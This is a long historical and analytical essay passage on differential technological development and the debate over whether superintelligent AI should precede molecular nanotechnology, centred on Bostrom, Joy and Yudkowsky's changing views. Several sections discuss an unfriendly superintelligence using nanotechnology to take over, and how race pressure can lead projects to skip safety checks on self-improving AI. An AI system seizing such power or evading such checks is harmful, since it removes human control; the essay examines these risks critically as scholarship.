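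Bostrom thinks people can influence how quickly technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposes differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biotechnology, governments would speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they would try to deploy defences before many independent powers could attack.

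The basic idea is much older than the name. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the Mohists, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi in the Warring States period. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack to make aggression impractical.

Bostrom puts superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, together with intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, because each could reduce many risks at once.

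The great advantage of a slowdown over a permanent ban is that it only has to last until the protective technology arrives. If inspections can delay assemblers for ten years and a friendly superintelligence arrives in the eighth, it hardly matters that someone would have evaded the inspectors in the eleventh.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could sort technologies in this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his argument that the parts of technology are too intertwined for people to suppress one alone. He expected any separation of useful subjects from harmful ones to "diffuse into nothing in a decade". That is a serious objection to keeping nanotechnology for medicine and out of weapons forever, but a less serious one for Bostrom's purpose, since a decade's lead for superintelligence might be enough.

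*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that differential development may require more coordination than countries can achieve. It also lists advanced AI among the technologies to delay, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's policy of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones and still conclude, unlike him, that superintelligence should be delayed, because superintelligence might be either protective or dangerous.

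### Joy's proposal to give the technologies up

In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was concerned with nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent robots. He argued, as Bostrom later did of assemblers, that these would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them.

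Joy did not want to rely on protective technologies. He feared an active shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to defend, as an immune system can attack its own body. He also thought developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He would presumably have said the same of a superintelligence.

His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. American officials had concluded that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them spares terrorists that effort. The same reasoning gives a country that is ahead in nanotechnology a good reason not to finish an assembler design that its enemies could steal.

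But relinquishment can also fail, as it did with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme for about two decades. The world survived that breach, but by Bostrom's reasoning it might not survive a similar one involving replicators.

Joy accepted that verification would be hard. Inspectors in 1945 could separate military from commercial nuclear work fairly well, and they could detect tests by their radioactivity. But companies will want to use nanotechnology everywhere, and the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the more legitimate work inspectors have to examine. Joy expected them to need access to computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He thought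 all this was difficult but possible.

Slowing a technology is easier than giving it up, and governments do it routinely. *We can prevent progress* cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which slows the pharmaceutical industry even though drug companies could make a lot of money by moving faster. Drug regulation works because companies want to sell their products openly. Such regulation would not stop a secret weapons laboratory, but it could delay the published research and commercial equipment that the laboratory relies on.

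### Whose cooperation each plan needs

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world but did nothing to oppose it. In August 1999 den Otter told him that this made no sense, because the race was too important for good sportsmanship. Yudkowsky replied that he could not stop nanotechnology from being developed and could only discourage the people he had influence over, "who are probably the best of all evils". If the Foresight Institute's friends stopped work, he argued, somebody more careless would build the first assembler. He also thought that a fight among transhumanists would improve nobody's chances, since it would invite attacks on AI researchers.

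This is a good argument when careless developers are close behind careful ones. If the careless ones are twenty years behind, persuading the careful ones to stop could gain most of those twenty years. Yudkowsky did not say how far behind he thought the careless developers were.

He gave a more general version in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) classifies plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate:

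- A **local** strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place.
- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most members of some large group to act, such as most voters or most countries.
- A **unanimous** strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can ruin it.

A small group can usually speed up a good technology. Slowing a dangerous one requires the cooperation of a majority, and halting it altogether tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than achieving a worldwide political change. People who attempt such a change can expect to spend decades on it, and most movements never succeed.

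He therefore advised people to ask how far they can realistically speed up or slow down a technology, and which order they would prefer within those limits, instead of asking whether humanity should develop it. If AI is naturally twenty years away and nanotechnology eighty, no plausible policy will make nanotechnology come first. If they are five years apart, as he had believed in 1999, a well-funded project or a strict treaty might reverse the order.

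The classification explains why someone with little political power would rather build AI than campaign against assemblers. It shows that speeding up AI is easier, but not that it is safer. A hundred million dollars will also speed up a careless project, and starting one doesn't require worldwide agreement. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky says that if AI can improve very suddenly, a careful project has to succeed at its first attempt and finish before every less careful one. The careful project's most urgent rivals are then other AI projects, and money spent on speeding up AI in general helps them too.

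The classification also assumes that many people are trying to build the dangerous technology. Slowing a technology is a majoritarian task when thousands of companies want it, but if only a few laboratories are working on it, a few funders can slow it considerably by putting their money elsewhere.

### Whether nanotechnology needs AI

All these plans assume that nanotechnology could come first. Dan Fabulich denied this on the Extropians list on 11 July 2000. He had been thinking about Geniebusters, a website by the nanotechnology sceptic Lyle Burkhead. Burkhead asked whether anyone could think of a system, of any size, that could take anything apart while recording what it removed layer by layer. Fabulich thought most of Burkhead's claims were wrong, but this question led him to an argument about ordinary buildings.

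Fabulich argued that the first universal assembler would let engineers put an atom in the right place but would not give them an automatic way to turn a design into a large object. They would be in the same position as builders today, who have machines that can lift beams and pour concrete, some of them controlled by computers. People still have to organise the work, and nobody can give robots a pile of steel and concrete and a set of blueprints and have them build a skyscraper.

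He accepted that investors would spend heavily on this problem, since a machine that could copy any object would be extremely valuable. But he thought they might not solve it in the twenty-first century, and that progress would be as gradual as in robotics. In his view, an AI could solve it quickly, so AI would be the technology that made nanotechnology useful, and people who hoped to get nanotechnology or uploading before AI were wasting their time.

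The economist Robin Hanson agreed the next day that nanotechnology would arrive gradually, and estimated that it would add little to the economy. He treated it as better factory equipment. Manufacturing was about 17% of the American economy, and he estimated that about 20% of income goes to physical capital. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3.5%, so making all factory equipment free would enrich the country by about as much as one ordinary year of growth. He thought AI or uploading would be a far bigger change because either could make labour cheap in every industry. His one disagreement with Fabulich was over whether uploading needs advanced nanotechnology. He argued that one brain scan might be worth billions of dollars because its owner could sell the work of the copies made from it. Somebody might therefore pay for a slow and expensive scanning method, as people had paid to read one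 human genome.

John Clark, another member of the list, thought Hanson's 17% was much too small. He would have added farming, construction, most transport and much of the service industry, since people who could make a new machine on the spot wouldn't need a repairman. Hanson replied that Clark was imagining Santa Claus. Hanson himself assumed only "atomic-precision factories", which people would still have to work out how to use. He later granted that such a factory might make most of its own parts, including simple computers and machine tools, but said it would still fall short of what Clark imagined.

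Hanson's calculation is a useful correction to the idea that the first assembler would transform the economy overnight. But it measures what factories are worth to consumers, so it is little help in judging weapons. Nuclear warheads matter a great deal militarily, even though they are a tiny part of any country's economy.

The rest of the thread was about whether assembly takes intelligence. Clark conceded that without AI, designing a complex machine would be as difficult as it is now. But in a message that Hanson answered on 13 July, he maintained that handling atoms is much simpler than handling the parts on an assembly line. Hanson doubted that anyone could throw "nanodust" at the plans for a bridge and have it build the bridge, because construction takes intelligence, as design does. Robert Bradbury asked how one would then measure the IQ of a bacterium. Hanson's next message quotes Bradbury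 as saying that parts can assemble themselves if somebody shakes them together, and that the hard task is designing parts that will do so.

Clark also pointed to biology as proof that molecular assembly needs little brainpower. Fabulich answered that evolution had spent millions of years developing DNA and the body, and might well have produced something that does a harder job than screwing in rivets. That is true, but it concerns how hard the machinery is to invent, and a bacterium that already exists copies itself without help.

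The main reason to doubt Fabulich's conclusion is that engineers might be able to make a terrible weapon long before they could make a skyscraper, which was his example. A skyscraper is large and has to be exactly right, while a destructive replicator would be microscopic, like a bacterium, and would only have to copy itself and do damage. Somebody would still have to design the replicator, and even Clark agreed that AI would help a great deal with that.

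Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology might arrive without AI. A team of engineers might painstakingly assemble anything more complicated than plain diamond, watching for errors, and automate the process later. Hanson said this view was already popular among the nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation. Bradbury agreed that the work would take a great many nanoengineers, but he argued that they had to be starting high school in 2000 if diamond-like assembly was going to work by 2010, as its supporters predicted. He doubted that thousands of teenagers were planning such a career.

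Slow assembly by hand would make the arrival of nanotechnology less sudden, but the order would still matter because Yudkowsky's two worries, a change in the military balance and the arrival of nanocomputers, require only a few expensive products. Slow development would also make it harder to say which technology came first. If nanotechnology develops over forty years, superintelligence could arrive after the first molecular machines but early enough to stop the first dangerous replicators, which is the order that matters for Bostrom's argument.

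Fabulich did not say how intelligent the AI would have to be, and his conclusion depends on it.

| What people need in order to build dangerous nanotechnology | What can come first |
|---|---|
| Human engineers and ordinary software | Either technology |
| AI that is good at molecular design but is not a superintelligence | Either technology, and progress in AI brings nanotechnology closer |
| A superintelligence | Only superintelligence |

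Only in the last case is there no race and no need to hurry, because superintelligence will come first however long it takes. The middle case is awkward for Bostrom because, if moderately capable AI is enough to build assemblers, a policy of developing AI as fast as possible also speeds up the nanotechnology that superintelligence is supposed to precede.

### Whether "AI first" means both at once

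Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argues that an AI thinking a million times as fast as a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week, so relying on human hands and deliveries would be extremely slow for it. The AI would therefore look for a faster way to change the physical world. Nanotechnology would suit this purpose because molecular machines work quickly and can build more machines from atoms, which are readily available and identical within each kind.

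If that is right, people may get superintelligence and nanotechnology within weeks or months of each other. The order would then matter mainly because it decides who has the first assembler. That would be a company or government if nanotechnology came first, and probably the superintelligence itself otherwise.

This is good for humanity if the superintelligence is friendly and keeps the technology away from people who would misuse it. If it is unfriendly, nanotechnology is one of the tools it uses to win, and Yudkowsky thought that an AI with such a tool could rearrange the solar system unopposed. Nanotechnology does not add a large separate risk in either case. The serious exception is a superintelligence that obeys its owners, because they might order it to build weapons. Building superintelligence first would then give assemblers to the same governments that Gubrud expected to fight over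 them, and sooner than those governments could have built them on their own.

The exception also limits what differential development can do. Before superintelligence, people can slow nanotechnology by withholding funding or restricting equipment. Afterwards, those measures may have no effect, and only the AI or the people who control it will be able to hold nanotechnology back.

### Where the two technologies stand

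In 2026, AI is far ahead of molecular nanotechnology. AI systems do much of the work of professional programmers and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while nobody has built a molecular assembler. Joy had expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, with the help of molecular electronics. A single AI chip from 2022 comes close to that at low precision, and its manufacturer still makes the transistors by photolithography, so AI has come this far without nanotechnology.

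The most careful public forecast for nanotechnology is in Benedict Bruckamp's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, which first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022 under the name Ben Snodin. Bruckamp considers any technology that uses molecular machinery to make a wide range of excellent products quickly and cheaply, which is a little broader than Drexler's assembler. Bruckamp calls AI "transformative" if it changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

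| Question | Bruckamp's estimate |
|---|---|
| Is advanced nanotechnology possible at all? | 20–70% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first? | 1–2% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 after transformative AI? | About 3% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 either way? | 4–5% |
| When will it arrive, if it is possible? | Around 2110 (median) |

Bruckamp calls these numbers very rough and unstable. The main evidence for a late date is slow progress. IBM researchers moved single atoms with a microscope in 1989, and the technique has not improved much since. Nobody had yet used protein structures to hold molecules in position and assemble them, which is perhaps the first step on the path Drexler proposed. Bruckamp guessed that researchers had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years. Well-directed funding was only $10 million to $100 million a year, mostly at Zyvex and at a project run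 by Canadian Bank Note. Both used microscopes to place atoms, which Bruckamp did not think was the most promising method. Hanson had guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

The 3% comes from multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI then produces it in time. The estimate for transformative AI now looks much too low. Raising it to 80% and leaving the other two unchanged gives 16% instead of 3%. The 40% should probably rise as well, because AI that arrives earlier has more years to produce nanotechnology before 2040. AI progress since 2022 therefore makes early nanotechnology more likely, but mostly in worlds where very powerful AI has come first.

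80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later profile based largely on Bruckamp's work, reaches a similar judgement about urgency. The risks might be significant and few people are working on them, but there is also little investment in developing the technology. Bruckamp expected many years of obvious warning signs, with companies and universities working on the technology as openly as they work on AI.

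This makes Bostrom's fourth premise much less important. People might still be able to change the order, but the expected order is already the one he wanted. In the worked example, humanity had a 70% chance of survival with superintelligence first and 56% with nanotechnology first. If superintelligence is already 95% likely to come first, making that certain adds only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival.

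The order could still change if AI short of superintelligence made nanotechnology easy. Some evidence for this comes from protein design, where Drexler expected engineers to start. Specialised AI models already design new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could do so too, by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding across the five targets, although specialised models had helped supply sequences and pick candidates.

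This supports Fabulich's claim that AI would speed up molecular engineering and Bradbury's claim that design is the hard part, since a protein folds into shape by itself once a laboratory has made it. But neither GPT-6.2 nor any of the specialised models is a superintelligence, so this work is some evidence against Fabulich's conclusion that nanotechnology cannot come first. The work is also far from producing an assembler, because a protein that sticks to a target does not build anything. Engineers would have to combine many kinds of protein into a machine that assembles other molecules in a programmed order.

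If AI started to bring assemblers close, people could try to speed up the defences, as Bostrom proposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on this in a world where many people have advanced AI, because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Slowing nanotechnology looks more practical than it did in 2000, because so few people fund it. Bruckamp advises against speeding it up, since its effects could be very good or very bad and faster progress might be hard to reverse, and even warns against publicity that makes it sound exciting. In a field this small, such restraint could make a real difference without a treaty.

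## The race to build AI before nanotechnology

Late in 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he wanted AI quickly to beat the nanotechnologists. In the message that Brown quoted, he wrote that if nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, grey goo would do it a few years later. He added that he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would only put it in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. He could therefore get AI first only by building it faster.

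Yudkowsky was in a hurry before he gave this reason. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from that September, he wrote that some generation would eventually face a choice between the Singularity and extinction, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" He did not think it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities he was discussing varied between 0% and 90%.

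Den Otter objected that nobody could rely on surviving. Yudkowsky answered that people could not assume they had a 90% chance of surviving, but could behave as if they did. He thought the world had only two stable states, a Singularity and death in a nuclear war or nanowar, so people could effectively choose only between them. If that is right, even a poor chance of a good AI is better than no chance. But he also needed dates to establish how fast anyone has to work.

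### The urgency of 1999

In January 1999 Yudkowsky still called nanotechnology a wild card that might arrive at any time or never. By 25 March he had estimated dates that placed a nanowar before AI. In the message where he put humanity's chance at no more than 30%, he wrote that the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020 and that a nanowar would come before 2015. Even on his most optimistic estimate, Elisson, the seed AI he hoped to build, could be finished in 2006, while the earliest possible nanowar was in 2003.

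He also gave a better reason for hurrying than he had in September. He wrote that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush because the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. The case for haste therefore depends on how likely humanity is to destroy itself in any given year.

Later that day, Yudkowsky went further in a reply to den Otter, who wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky told him that "almost regardless" of how likely an AI was to be hostile, he would have a better chance of getting whatever he wanted by creating one as fast as possible. If superintelligent AIs were hostile, Yudkowsky argued, superintelligent humans would almost certainly be hostile too, and only the first person to become superintelligent would survive.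 He said den Otter's chance of being that person was one in six billion to begin with and could not possibly exceed one in a hundred.

This is a fair reply to den Otter, but it compares haste with only one alternative. Someone who wanted to delay AI to make it safer for everyone would not need to win a race against six billion people. Yudkowsky also assumed that waiting greatly increased the chance of a deadly war.

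In October, Yudkowsky argued for haste by comparing two mistakes. He wrote that going slowly when one should have gone fast would have much worse consequences than going fast when one should have gone slowly. This is true if an AI built in a hurry is about as safe as one built carefully. In that case, delay kills everyone if nanotechnology is close, while haste merely produces a good AI early if nanotechnology is far away. But if hurrying makes the AI unfriendly, haste kills everyone too, and the two mistakes are equally bad.

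Yudkowsky had come close to this worry in August, when he wondered in a message to den Otter whether he was as naive about the abuse of AI as he thought Zyvex was about military nanotechnology. Perhaps, he wrote, any technology capable of saving the world would be "capable of blowing it up two years earlier". He guessed that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, no AI would spend long being smart enough to be dangerous but stupid enough for someone to control. Such a jump would protect people from a government that controlled an AI, but not from an AI with bad goals of its own, and it would leave programmers less time to notice those goals.

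### How the *Plan* set its deadline

*The Plan to Singularity* turned these messages into a method. Yudkowsky called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. To find out what needed changing, he estimated when each technology would arrive at the "current rate, no Singularity", or CRNS. Each estimate assumes that nobody speeds up the technology and that none of the others is available to help develop it.

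| Technology | Yudkowsky's CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices linking brains to computers to raise intelligence | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

He then looked for technologies that had to arrive before nanotechnology and asked how hard each would be to speed up. AI was ten years behind, and he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to accelerate, so he considered it basically impossible to develop before nanotechnology. He therefore concluded that AI was the technology to back, with 2010 as the target date.

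Aiming to finish an AI in 2010 was risky, because if nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by then, the AI had only an even chance of arriving first. Yudkowsky preferred 2005, which was safer by his own figures. His earlier curve, centred on 2012, gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. If the other 35% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, an AI finished in 2005 would have had a more than 80% chance of coming first.

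Yudkowsky wanted AI to develop as fast as the early Web had, in order to close a ten-year gap. He did not think one private team could manage it, so he proposed an open-source AI architecture that companies could use, at first as a tool for writing and debugging software. He expected cheaper programming to attract money and programmers because businesses spent so much on computing, and he expected the resulting industry to improve the AI until a special project could build the seed AI. He guessed he would need about $100,000 to begin and access to $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

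The plan carried a risk that he did not consider. It would have helped many companies develop advanced AI, and any of them might have built a seed AI before his own project did. That hardly matters to someone who would accept almost any superintelligence. After July 2000 he added a note calling much of the document obsolete, because the new Singularity Institute planned to use a private research team and might not need an industry. The urgency remained, and that October the institute guessed on its website that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

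The date for nanotechnology had the least support, though everything else depended on it. Yudkowsky started from experts' guesses, including a prediction of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995. He moved the date earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments. He admitted that he was not explaining where his numbers came from. Before setting a date, an engineer would want to know what stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, and how long the software would take. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not find any account of these.

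Elsewhere in the document he was more careful, saying it was equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly, and that people could count neither on finishing by 2005 nor on having until 2020. But he planned for the early date because he expected the world to end in nanotechnological war if nobody intervened. He therefore thought people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. For example, he thought people who preferred uploading should not sabotage AI projects, because a fight would make both uploading and AI less likely and a nanowar more likely.

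### His example of a choice

Yudkowsky used two unnamed actions to illustrate his way of choosing between futures. His method is to multiply the probability of each future by its value, add the results for each action, and pick the action with the higher total. He gave probabilities for a nanowar and for a Singularity, and the remaining probability must belong to futures in which neither has happened.

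| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not say what the actions were or which he would choose. Action 1 makes both a Singularity and a nanowar more likely and leaves a smaller chance that the outcome stays undecided, so it resembles a policy of haste.

If a nanowar is worth 0, a Singularity 1, and a future with neither *r*, then action 1 is worth 0.5 + 0.2*r* and action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*r*. Action 2 is worth more when 0.15*r* is greater than 0.05, or when *r* is greater than one third. Haste, which is action 1, is therefore better only if continued survival without superintelligence is worth less than a third as much as a Singularity.

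The right value of *r* depends on what happens next. Suppose, as Yudkowsky believed, that a world with neither outcome must eventually have one or the other, and that only the final outcome matters. Then *r* is the probability that the final outcome will be a Singularity.

- If a Singularity remains favoured over a nanowar by five to three, as in action 1, *r* is 62.5%. Action 2 wins by about 67% to 62.5%.
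- If *r* is 30%, the most that Yudkowsky allowed humanity in March 1999, action 1 wins by 56% to 55.5%.
- If *r* is zero because a nanowar is certain, action 1 wins by 50% to 45%.

So even at 30%, the advantage of haste is half a percentage point, which a tiny change in any of the numbers could reverse. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic himself and relied on rough comparisons, and that if the advice depended on minor changes in the model, the model was the wrong way to make the decision. By that rule, his example clearly supports haste only when *r* is close to zero. People who see some value in further decades of ordinary human life, whatever comes afterwards, would also set *r* higher than he did.

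The example has no column for a Singularity that goes badly. This omission doesn't affect the comparison if waiting would not change the chance of a good Singularity, because the same discount applies whether it happens now or later. But if people could use the extra time to make AI safer, a later Singularity would be worth more, and action 2 would be the better choice at a lower *r*.

### Plans for losing the race

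Yudkowsky thought a 2005 deadline was possible to meet but "damned tenuous", so he also planned for losing the race. He considered the brute-force seed AI the best preparation, but the *Plan* describes several others.

One was to put survival stations in space. They would have to support life indefinitely, have room for a growing population, be out of the line of fire, and exist before military nanotechnology did. The last condition was a problem because, on the schedule he had given den Otter, military goo would arrive three months before spaceships. He therefore wanted engineers to do as much of the design as possible in advance, and suggested that his group might begin by funding a paper on what a station would need. His aim was to save the species rather than himself or any other particular person.

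He wrote that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually build an AI and there would be a Singularity. This fits badly with treating survival without AI as nearly worthless. By this reasoning, a few hundred people in orbit would have had most of what he wanted if nobody attacked them, and so would six billion people on Earth if they could avoid a nanowar for long enough.

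He also considered using nanotechnology to enhance human brains. Tiny devices attached to neurons would change how a person's brain processed information, in the hope of making them clever enough to write the brute-force AI or rescue humanity in some other way. He recognized that machines able to work safely inside a living brain are much harder to build than weapons that operate in the open air. The weapons would probably come first, unless people designed the devices in advance, relied on the generosity of whoever controlled nanotechnology, or took large risks with the patient.

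Yudkowsky had a milder idea that required no nanotechnology: people might learn to notice when they were rationalising by watching images of their own brain activity. He hoped some would become so hard to corrupt that a desperate government might trust them with its new power. He gave this only a "fringe probability" and said he mentioned it mainly because such people would be nice to have around.

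His last plan was a contingency for nuclear war, which he thought the prospect of nanotechnology alone might provoke. He expected such a war to set humanity back by ten to fifty years and then leave the survivors in much the same race as before. To help AI come first the second time, he proposed storing AI research and knowledge of computer hardware where it might survive, perhaps in Australia, along with a time capsule meant to last a thousand years.

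Whether such a capsule would help depends on its contents. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to preserve the knowledge of how to build AI, but he did not mention how to make it friendly, which nobody knew. By his own reasoning a year later, it would have been dangerous to leave the survivors of a nuclear war instructions for building AI without instructions for making it friendly.

### Haste with a Friendly AI

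By June 2001 Yudkowsky had become more selective about what kind of AI should come first. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design an AI with good goals and then discussed policy. It repeated the asymmetry he had explained to John Marlow that January and concluded that Friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first".

He also suggested how AI might help before it was superintelligent. A Friendly AI of roughly human ability working in nanotechnology could eagerly design defences and refuse to design weapons. This would slow down a laboratory that depended on such AIs, though he recognised that an employer might instead buy a less intelligent AI with no conscience.

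More importantly for the timetable, he argued that progress in computer chips was a reason to hurry, even without nanotechnology. He thought faster computers made an AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. When AI first became possible, only brilliant researchers would be able to build it, and he hoped they could also make it friendly. Some years later, much less able people could build one. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after AI became feasible.

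Research can make friendliness easier to achieve, but this argument treats its difficulty as fixed because faster computers do not reduce it. Yudkowsky himself distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a theory of friendliness from the intelligence needed to apply one, which is usually much lower. If somebody publishes a good theory during a ten-year delay, less able builders working after the delay may be safer than brilliant ones working before it.

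He did not expect to need the ten years. He thought making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work, so a careful project would be only slightly slower than a careless one. This estimate let him demand a Friendly AI and keep the urgency of the *Plan*. But he thought a project that ignored friendliness would get ahead if computing power became so abundant that people could evolve AIs instead of designing them, and that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

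One of his safeguards shows how a race could make even a careful project less safe. He proposed that an AI improving itself should stop after, say, 50,000 unchecked changes and call its programmers. But he added that the whole process had to be fast enough not to give a careless rival a significant advantage. A team with a small lead would have less time for checking, and might have to choose between skipping the checks and losing to a rival that had never planned any.

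Yudkowsky opposed regulation. He expected a committee or Congress to require whatever sounded plausible, such as unbreakable laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such laws would not work. He also argued that a court could not tell whether programmers had really made an AI friendly. He compared this with a law requiring well-organised code, which would only force bad programmers to write code that looked well organised. He preferred to trust that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects. His objection about courts is a good one, but his trust in the smartest researchers is less convincing, because a very intelligent person can be reckless.

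He also rejected Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish the technology. Joy wrote that "we" must give it up, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could stop progress in computing. He expected a failed ban to slow AI relative to nanotechnology and put countries or groups that cared less about friendliness in the lead. He therefore recommended choosing the technology one likes and speeding it up, the kind of plan he later called local.

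Yudkowsky's argument reflected his view that someone who found every existential risk equally unacceptable might reject a definite 20% risk in favour of a plan with an alleged 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. That would be a bad mistake, because the second plan has an 85.5% chance of ending in disaster. But this conclusion depends on his numbers, and the second plan would be safer if the chance of avoiding all risk were above 78%. In 2001 nobody knew whether a slowdown had a 5% or an 80% chance of working, and Yudkowsky's confidence that it would fail came partly from his belief that there was very little time.

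### Giving up the race

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. In the most important one, he compared his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He wrote that late in 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and understood what it would have done, so far as the proposal was coherent enough to do anything. He realized that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him and everyone else.

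He decided he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write an AI because he did not know how. This was hard to say in a field where people gained respect by having a program, or at least by being ready to start one. He also said part of him had not wanted to slow what had seemed like progress towards the Singularity.

The essay bears on the race because Yudkowsky had been comparing himself with his rivals, and it can seem that you should hurry to beat a project more careless than yours. He now wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve". Even the best project in the world could kill everyone if its AI was unfriendly, however careless its rivals were. He had once told people that a project which stopped to work on safety would lose to one that didn't. He now thought people who said this found the prospect of losing much more real than the prospect of killing six billion people.

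The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. Legg wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and that it was trying to solve a harder problem than the others while allowing itself fewer methods. Legg concluded that somebody else would probably build the first powerful AI, and that Yudkowsky's work would not affect the outcome. He wanted people to make that first AI as safe as they could, even if they could not guarantee its safety.

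Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in reaching a goal sooner unless one knows that it is a good outcome. But he allowed that if doom was 99.9% likely anyway, people should use a plan that they knew had even a 1% chance of success. This resembles Yudkowsky's reasoning in 1999 but sets a stricter condition, since Yudkowsky had believed that doom was likely without knowing that his plan had any particular chance of working.

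Legg was right that others would get further with building AI. That is a good reason to help the leading projects with safety, as Yudkowsky had also proposed in 2001, but not to start another project whose developers don't know how to make its AI safe.

Yudkowsky still feared nanotechnology when he gave up the race. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, published the same year, described how it could make AI more dangerous. He quit because he had changed his mind about what would happen if he won. In his example, he had been assigning every Singularity a value of 1, but he now thought that one built in ignorance was worth about as much as a nanowar. He could therefore still prefer AI to come first without wanting anyone to rush.

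He did not immediately feel that he had plenty of time, either. In December 2002 he wrote that he wanted research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, but that this would take at least a hundred million dollars a year, and nobody was offering it. Meanwhile, he added, "Moore's Law goes on ticking." He was referring to the time pressure from improving computer chips, which *Creating Friendly AI* had also described, and he did not mention assemblers.

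### How the dates turned out

There was no nanowar in 2003 or by 2015, and nobody had built an assembler by 2026. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. If he split the remaining 5% evenly between earlier and later dates, he saw only about a one in forty chance of it taking longer. His dates assumed that no Singularity or other new technology would interfere, and none did before 2020, so it is fair to judge the forecast by what happened. A single miss could be bad luck, but one this large suggests that his range was far too narrow.

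His predictions about AI were more accurate. No superintelligence arrived in 2020, and his own project met neither of its target dates, but AI was advancing quickly by then. He was wrong about which technology would be ahead, however. He had expected AI to need ten years of deliberate acceleration to catch up with nanotechnology, but AI pulled far ahead while nanotechnology hardly advanced.

The website Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed predictions, records the 1999 forecast as a greater than 70% chance that nanotechnology would be developed between 2003 and 2015. In the March message, however, Yudkowsky gave 2003 as the earliest date for a nanowar and expected one before 2015. His 70% was the chance that humanity would not reach the Singularity. That prediction has not failed yet, since humanity has neither reached a Singularity nor died out, though most of his reasons for such a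 high figure no longer apply.

The failed dates are very weak evidence about whether nanotechnology would be dangerous if somebody developed it. Nobody has had the chance to fight a nanowar, so the absence of one since 1999 is no evidence that people would avoid it. The failed dates also don't show that the order of the two technologies is unimportant.

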